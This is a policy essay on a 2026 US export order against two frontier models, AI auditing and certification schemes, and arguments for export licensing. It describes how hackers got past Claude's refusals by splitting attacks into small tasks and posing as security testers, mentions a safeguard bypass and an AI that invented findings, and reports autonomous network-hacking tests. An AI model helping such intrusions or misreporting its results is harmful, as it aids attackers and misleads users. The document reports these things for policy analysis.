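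The fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too limited to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. Commerce evidently accepted less than officials had reportedly demanded. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts during the talks said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present.

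The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 then passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes what Amazon's technique had unlocked as routine defensive work, so by Anthropic's own account the company was now blocking harmless work more thoroughly. Within days of the relaunch, some users complained that coding was more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

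CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government finding, and good safeguards can still have a specific weakness. But if the summary is fair, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the department acted.

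At a House hearing in July, members asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, about the evidence. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had found before 12 June.

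### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at Commerce the next day. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had preceded the order, but the talks to end it involved several agencies. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and a senior Treasury technology official among the participants, with Commerce leading.

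On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether unrestricted models had similar abilities, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement. It also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for emerging technologies. Kessler later answered that "is-informed" letters need no sign-off from other departments, which covers the military-intelligence ground but not obviously the emerging-technology one.

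The members wanted a reply by 26 June. That day, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, with the first relaxation of the order.

| Date | What Commerce did | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign nationals | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Still offline | Open to more than 100 American institutions |
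| 30 June | Withdrew the requirement for both models | Back worldwide from 1 July | Open to approved American organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The 26 June letter restored access to Mythos, the more dangerous version, first. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners", whom he listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying he could change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The sequence makes sense if Commerce was concerned with who had the model rather than which version was safer, since Mythos had a short list of known customers and Fable had the general public.

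Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models and said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

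According to the letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own list is more specific. Before it broadly releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide engineers to help them. It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It will also set up joint research teams, supply computing power for government testing, and work towards a voluntary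 security standard for the whole industry. Separately, it began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded.

Commerce had therefore used an export power to restrict access, and it lifted the restriction after a new classifier, government testing and a set of promises. Access came back through an exemption and then the order's withdrawal, not a license, so the episode provides almost no evidence about how well licensing a model would work. Commerce also published no criteria for imposing or lifting the order. Other developers cannot learn from the three letters how good at hacking a model must be to prompt an order, or how reliable a classifier must be to get one lifted.

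### OpenAI's launch, the lawsuit and the months since

OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released on 26 June, the day of the second letter, went through a similar process without an export order. OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a few "trusted partners" whose involvement it had disclosed to officials. Semafor calls these partners government-approved, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed in July.

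Kessler's testimony helps explain why a developer would agree to such a request. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that any company tempted to hold back now knows BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" to restrict how widely the company's models spread.

The issue in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is whether the government lawfully has those tools. Legion, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion claims that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

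No ruling or dismissal had been reported by early December 2026. The government's obvious argument is that the case became moot when Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Legion could reply that he expressly kept the option of reimposing it. Until a court decides whether the order was lawful, it is a precedent only for what Commerce is willing to do.

A nonprofit watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

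By early December, there was also no public report of Commerce putting another model under a similar order. But is-informed letters are private, so that is weak evidence that there have been no others. The June order was hard to miss because it took a widely used product offline overnight, whereas a letter about a model the public had never used could easily go unnoticed.

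## The case for trusted infrastructure

Commerce published no criteria for the June 2026 order, so a foreign company deciding whether to build on an American model has no rule to consult. Supporters of trusted infrastructure think this uncertainty drives customers away and that public rules with credible checks would attract them. In the essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen also argues that the first country to build such checks will win the most valuable markets and set the rules its allies adopt.

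### How trust could win markets

Nguyen's argument starts with a buyer who can't judge the product. Nguyen says most organisations buying frontier AI understand little about how it behaves. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients at night, for example, knows that the system will sometimes be wrong, but not when, and its engineers may be unable to find out why after a mistake. The hospital still has to answer to patients, regulators and its insurer, so it has good reason to pay more for a system that an independent body has tested.

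Once enough buyers require the same checks in their contracts, every seller has to pass them, including foreign ones. The country that designed the checks thereby sets a rule in places where it has no authority. Nguyen cites aviation as a precedent, where foreign airlines adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners wanted them. Nguyen also thinks there is little time, because purchases made over about three years will tie buyers to their suppliers for a generation.

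On this account, China has a disadvantage abroad that better models won't remove. Beijing requires developers to get approval before they release generative AI to the public, which gives them a clear path to market at home. But a European procurement officer can't justify a purchase with a Chinese state certificate that nobody in their country recognises. Nguyen expects Chinese systems to win where price matters most and independently validated systems to win in hospitals, banks and government.

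The evidence that a lack of testing limits a product's adoption is mixed. Nguyen's main recent example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that manages people's email and calendars and spread quickly in January 2026. Within days, researchers found that attackers could exploit it remotely with one click, and that its official registry of add-ons contained more than 230 malicious packages. Businesses began to ban it. The bans support the claim, but OpenClaw's rapid spread shows that many people will hand over their private files without asking for any assurance. Frontier developers have also built worldwide businesses with very little independent certification.

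Chinese companies also operate in wealthier, more regulated markets. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper on AI exports by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that Huawei extended its hosted model service to nine more countries in April 2026, including Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The expansion doesn't show whether banks and hospitals there are buying the service, which Nguyen's prediction depends on.

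The same paper gives a working example of assurance opening a market. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia runs part of its Shaheen III supercomputer under a system of checks based on the conditions of its American export licence. Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the project's Commerce-approved security consultant and concedes that the project had unusual advantages, such as individually negotiated licence terms. These checks also had to satisfy the American government, whereas Nguyen's argument is about satisfying the customer.

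Besides tests before release, Nguyen proposes a protected, voluntary system for reporting AI near misses, like the one American airline staff use. An independent board within the Commerce Department would run it, separately from the agencies that punish companies, and Congress would give liability protection to those who report. Nguyen also wants Congress to spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation. Governments and companies would attach cryptographic credentials to important AI-generated content so that readers can check where it came from.

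The June dispute arguably gives supporters a better example than any in the essay. The White House learned of the Fable 5 bypass almost by chance. Under a working system of assurance, Amazon would also have reported it to a certifier with technical staff and a published scale of severity. The certifier could have told Anthropic what to fix and by when, and if the fault was bad enough, suspended its approval of the model for Americans and foreigners alike. Nguyen's reporting system could not do either alone, because it would have no enforcement power.

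### From a standard to a buyer's decision

Assurance works as a chain in which each organisation relies on the work of the one before it. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might want to know whether an American hosted model will refuse to help users attack computer networks.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Evidence about harms, and agreement among experts and companies | A written requirement, such as how reliably safeguards must block requests for attack code |
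| Evaluation | The model, its safeguards and a test procedure | Measurements |
| Audit | The measurements, the developer's records and interviews with staff | A judgement on whether the developer meets the requirement |
| Certification | The auditor's report | A certificate from an accredited body |
| Recognition | The certificate, and an agreement between governments | Acceptance by the German authorities |
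| Use | The accepted certificate | The bank's purchase, an insurer's price or a regulator's consent |

A gap in the standard, like the coffee pot's unexamined heating element, affects everyone who relies on that standard. Evaluators also have to deal with products that change after testing. A developer may loosen a filter, give the model a new tool or route some customers to another version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers, warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

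An auditor can also examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe one form of this as "portfolio blindness", where a developer has many versions of its models and the auditor sees only the best-behaved. For example, a favourable audit of Fable 5's safeguards would be very weak evidence about Mythos 5.

Money can corrupt the audit as well. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so its auditors will find this dependence hard to avoid. A certifier that competes for the same clients is also tempted to be lenient, and accreditation helps only if the accreditor is willing to withdraw it.

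Recognition can fail for political reasons. German officials might decide that an American certifier is too close to the companies it certifies, or withhold recognition to help a European competitor. At the last link, the bank may read too much into the certificate. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud but the auditor has promised much less.

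The bank and its insurer can also ignore the certificate, which would leave developers little reason to pay for one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's authors, has proposed an underwriting standard along these lines.

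### Audits, licensed verifiers and certified countries

Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues propose audits that cover the whole developer as well as its models. Auditors would see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in it.

First-level audits of one system take a few weeks to a few months. Auditors can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning and switch off the classifiers that block requests, but they rely heavily on what the company tells them. Second-level audits take months at least. Auditors interview staff, read records of decisions, repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

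A third-level auditor would stay for several years, with full access to the models' internals and authority to examine any area of concern. At the fourth level, auditors would continuously look for deliberate deception and could give what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation.

Audits at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable, the second possible by the middle of the year with enough investment, and the upper two not yet feasible. A government deciding whether foreigners may use a model with Mythos 5's hacking abilities would probably want assurance at the upper two levels, which nobody could then provide.

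The scheme also covers only closed models. One of Nguyen's replies to critics is that companies pay for compliance once or periodically, while distrust compounds. The scheme weakens that reply because Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with each level and want some of the monitoring to be continuous.

They would leave most auditing to private organisations, because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with new models. They also think it unwise for the state to control all AI oversight. But they don't trust a purely private system either, so they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

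Another design gives private regulators a state licence and a larger role. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. OSHA's private testing laboratories work somewhat like this, but they apply standards that others have written. Licensed AI regulators could devise their own methods and change them faster than an agency can change its rules. They might again compete by being lenient, so the government would have to measure results itself and revoke licences. As an incentive for developers, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed some protection in lawsuits for those that an approved verifier had certified.

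Neither design settles what happens at a border. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulator enforces minimum standards, and the regulator would oversee the companies. Countries with leading developers should find this easier to accept, since they would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors. Countries with little regulatory capacity could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

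Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They might also have to enforce this ban to keep their own certificates. International agreements usually suffer because each member hopes others will enforce them. Under this requirement, a country that didn't enforce the ban would lose its own access to markets, so members could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

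Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held a summit in November 2023, and several governments set up institutes to test frontier models. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed a network to develop common testing methods. But no organisation certifies countries for AI. The largest obstacle is probably that the United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their regulators.

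### The American AI Exports Program

The United States already has a policy of persuading other countries to build on its AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on exporting the American AI "technology stack", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) asked for public comments on the resulting American AI Exports Program that October, and the program's call for proposals appeared in the Federal Register (2026) the following April.

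Companies apply as consortia, each of which must offer all five layers of the stack: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare. American officials then present approved packages to foreign buyers as a menu. A package may get diplomatic support, referrals for federal financing and faster review of export licences, but Commerce does not promise to grant the licences.

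The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications to its American AI Exports programme (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*, 2026). In November it chose 33 consortia under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026), though selection did not give them sales contracts. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support with a single deal, without offering the whole stack (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). By then the programme had replaced "AI" in its name with "SI", for super intelligence.

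Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the United States the global leader in "trusted SI", but the detailed requirements mostly concern where a package comes from. Commerce presumes that hardware meets the requirement for American content if that content makes up at least 51 per cent of its value. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. An American company can build a package around a foreign open-weight model, unless the developer is from a "country of concern" such as China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for its home market, so a French model could go into a package for France but not one for Brazil.

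The programme requires much less assurance than Nguyen or Brundage and colleagues want, and its process is closer to a supplier's declaration than to certification. Applicants describe their own privacy and security measures and name the cybersecurity standards they would follow. Commerce considers whether these fit frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or comparable ones in the target market. The call for proposals does not require an independent body to test what the model could help a user do, or how well its safeguards work.

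Meeting published criteria does not entitle an applicant to selection, because Commerce decides whether each package is in the national interest without a fixed scoring formula. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their article appeared on 11 June, while applications were open, and Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two models the next day.

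### What has to be true

The case for trusted infrastructure depends on evaluators being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, on standards and auditors keeping up with new models, and on buyers valuing the resulting assurance. Brundage and colleagues point out that without credible audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. That is a good reason to want audits, but if only careful developers pay for them, those developers will be at a disadvantage. If buyers and insurers don't demand audits widely enough, governments will have to require them.

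A harder premise is that a model that passes is safe to offer to nearly anyone. A certifier can measure how often safeguards block requests for attack code, but can't know who will make those requests next year. This hardly matters if the safeguards hold, because a hostile intelligence service gets no more help with an attack than the bank in Frankfurt does. But if a patient, well-funded attacker can get past them, certification has given the customer that officials fear most access to the model.

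Mythos 5 is an awkward case for trusted infrastructure because no test of the model alone, however good, could clear it for everyone. Defenders want it because it can find and exploit software flaws, and attackers would want it for the same reason. Supporters would have to withhold it or let a certifier examine the customers too, and a public standard for customers would be much harder to write than one for safeguards.

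Finally, the exporting government has to honor the certificates. Even a German bank that fully trusts the auditors might hesitate to use a certified model if the Commerce Department could cut off access without warning and without saying which requirement the model had failed.

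## The case for export control

Supporters of export control treat whether a model operates safely and whether its users are safe as separate questions. Tests and audits can show whether a model does what its developer intended, but someone still has to decide who may use it. This distinction makes Mythos 5, a difficult case for a certifier, a good example for their argument.

The difference between authorized and unauthorized use matters most for hacking. A security firm hired to break into a company's network may type the same commands as a thief, and a model usually can't check whether the user has the company's permission.

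### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical tasks for Claude. The model then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

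Claude's training should have made it refuse to help the hackers, but they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and each task looked harmless on its own. A real tester might have sent nearly the same requests, so a filter strict enough to stop the hackers would probably have blocked many defenders too. This is the campaign's best support for export control, because the sender's identity was more useful than the content of the requests for telling an attack from a test. However, the hackers lied to Claude about their employer and could have lied on a licence application too.

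The hackers achieved little. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Woodward and Rogoyski note that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open-source, and thought the attacks were new in their coordination and volume.

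### AISI's test of two OpenAI models

Models have improved a great deal since then. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no deliberate weak route for models to find.

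The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the test network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier tests.

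Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. No security team was watching the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold but no passwords would have. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test required.

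AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not measure what an ordinary subscriber could do with the models. It better indicates what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards, stealing the weights or getting permission to use a less restricted version. OpenAI offers such a version only to security professionals it has approved. The company already chooses which customers can use it, and supporters of export control think a government should have the final say.

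### What governments know and how fast they can act

A developer sees a customer's account, payment and requests, but an intelligence agency might know that the customer is a front for a foreign military. The agency often can't share that with an auditor, and publishing it could expose the source. The nearest public example is the dispute over a South Korean customer of Anthropic that officials suspected of having ties to China.

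The June letter gave no evidence, so the public can't tell whether the officials were right. Developers also know things that governments don't. For example, Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign itself and then notified the authorities. A licensing office would need information from both governments and developers, and the developer's information would be especially important after the office had granted a licence.

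Another advantage of export law is that it already exists. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving the June letter. Biden White House officials, by contrast, spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy there and was interviewed in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026).

AI is advancing so quickly that a committee writing a standard for today's models could easily find those models obsolete by the time it finished. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks would become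 almost six times as long in a year.

### The value of a temporary lead

Supporters can support export controls even if they expect the American lead to be temporary. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the Financial Times' *China's own Mythos is coming* that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in April 2026, and that tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 months or more. During that time, defenders could use the better models to find and fix flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids before an adversary had a model that could exploit them.

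McGuire gives no calculation for the 18 months, but testers have found a gap. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on an easier simulated network, where an attack takes 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. AISI also sees the delay before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

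A lead over China could also help the United States regulate AI. McGuire told Schneider that the United States needs time to design good rules, and that some of its first attempts will slow its own developers. If China is close behind, Washington will be reluctant to accept that slowdown. Keeping the best technology from China could therefore give American regulators more freedom to require the assurance that supporters of trusted infrastructure want.

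McGuire's hardest argument for a certifier to answer is that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research. If an engineer in Beijing asks for help with a slow training program, a certified model should give it, because the answer is harmless. But enough such answers could reduce the American lead, even if the model works perfectly.

Extra months help only if defenders use them. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). McGuire expects defence to be harder still in biology, because defences against a disease are physical and take longer to distribute than a software update.

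Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. The agency blamed hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. These attacks are good evidence that criminals want AI, but weak evidence for licensing foreign customers of the best closed models, because those customers don't seem to have been the main problem.

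### Acting before there is proof

Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, so if officials wait for proof that a model is dangerous, that proof may come from an attack they can no longer prevent. McGuire told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that the government should act before a large public incident forces it to. He also cited CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who had likened AI to "digital nuclear weapons".

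If officials wrongly allow a model's release, the harm could be permanent, whereas wrongly holding it back for a month only makes its users wait a month.

This reasoning is much stronger for weights than for hosted models, which a provider can withdraw at any time. Even after a withdrawal, though, a spy keeps the stolen data and a rival laboratory keeps the answers it collected for training. But the argument could justify holding back almost any new model if officials don't have to say what evidence would change their minds. An emergency order is easier to defend if it expires on a fixed date unless the government produces evidence that the order is still needed.

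### Chips or models

People who accept most of these arguments still disagree about what to control. Many members of Congress focus on chips. Senator Jim Banks, whose bill would give American buyers priority for advanced chips, says that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Representative Brian Mast has also promoted controls on chip exports. John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, who lead the House bill on suspicious cloud customers, want to stop China from renting the chips it can't buy.

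Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, made the fullest case for chip controls in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June, the day before the order to Anthropic. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He answered the complaint that controls push China to make its own chips by saying that China had also built its own high-speed trains, batteries and drones, which no comparable American controls covered. He called Mythos a warning and said the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. But the bills he recommended mostly concern chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

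Other proposals protect models from imitation. Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that could lead to sanctions on Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models by querying them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). A bill like this punishes someone who trains a rival model on the answers, but it doesn't stop them from using the answers to break into a bank's computer systems.

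McGuire wants to control both chips and access to models. He would keep American models from China and from Chinese companies anywhere. He expects developers to release future models in tiers, first to the government and leading American companies and later to close allies, and points out that countries already share advanced weapons this way. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order restricted far more people than McGuire's proposal would, and McGuire criticised it as ad hoc. He called it "insane" that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let the chips behind them reach China.

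Beijing has considered similar measures. A Chinese proposal would apply simple licensing to weaker models and closer control to stronger ones, according to FDD, a Washington research institute (FDD, 2026).

Whether to control chips or models depends on which danger is more urgent. Chip controls slowly limit what a rival can build, while model controls immediately limit what a foreign user can do. The 2025 hackers used an American company's model, so a ban on chip sales would not have stopped them. The espionage campaign and AISI's test therefore support model controls more directly than chip controls, though a ban on using American models would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training its own.

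### Orders without published criteria

Critics object that a company can't comply with a rule it hasn't seen. It might spend billions of dollars on a model and then learn that it can't sell it abroad. McGuire says other developers must now wonder whether they will receive a similar letter as soon as someone finds a fault. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that, after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, the fear that officials could use export controls to discipline companies is understandable. In August, senators asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide that a model was too risky, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

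Supporters can reply that the government may have to issue an order before it has criteria. Officials who have just discovered a danger can't describe it precisely, and a temporary order gives them time to learn. They may also have good reason to keep some criteria classified. A published threshold could reveal which attacks worry the government most, or let a developer tune a model to score just below it. McGuire thinks publishing the secret standards behind the June executive order would probably help, but that the government could still use them unpublished because so few companies build frontier models.

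These replies justify less secrecy than Commerce used. The department could keep its test questions secret and still publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long the review lasts and who hears an appeal. Its November chip rule includes a numerical threshold that any data centre can check. The argument for publishing later also weakens with time, and the senators were still asking two months after the order. A private briefing might be enough for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it doesn't help a foreign bank deciding whether to buy from them.

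### The assumptions behind the case

Export control does more good than harm only if the model gives hostile users something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic disputed that assumption in June, when it used weaker models to reproduce the results of Amazon's bypass. AISI's test makes the assumption more plausible for the newest models, because GPT-5.6 Sol could not do what its successors did.

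The government must also be able to keep the capability from those users long enough to matter. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, licensing mainly burdens customers who obey the law.

Finally, export controls have to hurt adversaries more than allies. Hospitals and power companies abroad need good models to find flaws in their own systems, and an order that covers every foreigner would deny them those models. A rule limited to a few dangerous capabilities and a few hostile states would avoid most of this harm, but officials would need a reliable way to tell an allied hospital from someone pretending to be one.

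## The case for combining licences with assurance

Under a third position on frontier AI, the state keeps its power to refuse foreign customers, but developers and customers can earn its permission with evidence that meets published requirements. For example, one way to tell an allied hospital from an impostor is to make it prove its identity before it gets access and to keep checking afterwards. Nuclear suppliers have long done something similar by selling reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections.

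The argument for combining licences with certificates is that a certificate covers the model but not its future users, while a licence covers the customer but doesn't strengthen the model's safeguards. A certificate is enough for most models, because a hostile user gains little from them, but a government would want both for a model like Mythos 5.

Combining licences with assurance requires a customer to satisfy two sets of examiners, so it is slower and more expensive than using either alone. It is worthwhile only if the assurance evidence affects the government's decision. If officials can refuse an applicant who meets every requirement, and needn't explain why, assurance only adds paperwork to export control.

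### A hospital network applies for a restricted model

Suppose a group of ten Danish hospitals wants a model with Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The group's engineers would use the model to look for flaws that criminals could exploit in the hospitals' own software, from patient records to the network that connects the infusion pumps.

The hospitals would have to prove their identity and ownership, and name the employees and contractors who would use the model. They would also list the computer systems they own or have permission to test. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude they were testing clients' defences, and the model had nothing to check this against. The developer could use this list to refuse requests aimed at other systems, although a determined user might disguise them. An independent auditor would check how well the hospitals protect their accounts, since anyone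 who stole an engineer's password could use the model too.

The developer would need an independent evaluation of the exact version the hospitals would use, including its limits on users and targets. It would also have to show that it can detect misuse and cut off one customer without disrupting service for the others, which Anthropic could not do with its foreign users in June.

The Danish authorities could vouch for the hospitals and promise to prosecute anyone who misuses the model. The American authorities would check whether an owner or contractor has ties to a hostile state, which an auditor usually can't do. In return, they would have to give the hospitals a decision by a fixed date and an appeal to someone other than the official who refused. If secrecy prevents a full explanation, officials could still say whether the problem is the model, the hospitals' security or a particular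 person.

The arrangement's main practical benefit would be that, when something goes wrong after approval, access could be cut only as widely as the problem requires. If researchers find a way past the safeguards, the developer may have to pause access for everyone. If a hospital loses a password, only that hospital's access needs to be paused. If an agency learns that a contractor works for a foreign military, the contractor can lose access while the hospitals keep it. But a patient spy could still get a job at a hospital and pass every check, and the misuse might only show up in the logs later.

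### Approved data centres and the Emirati terms

American export law already has a version of this for goods. BIS created its validated end-user programme in 2007 so that vetted companies in China could receive specified items without a licence for each shipment. It soon added India, and in 2024 it extended the programme to data centres that wanted advanced chips. A data-centre operator had to describe its owners, its customers and its physical and computer security, report regularly, and let American officials inspect the site. The United States also sought assurances from the host government.

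An approved company can, however, meet all the programme's requirements and still lose its status because the policy changes. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the validated status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China, with 120 days' notice. It described the status as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and did not base the decision on any breach of the conditions. BIS later let the factories continue under annual approvals.

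The United Arab Emirates accepted broader terms. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a partnership around a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against the diversion of American technology, and to invest in data centres in the United States. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

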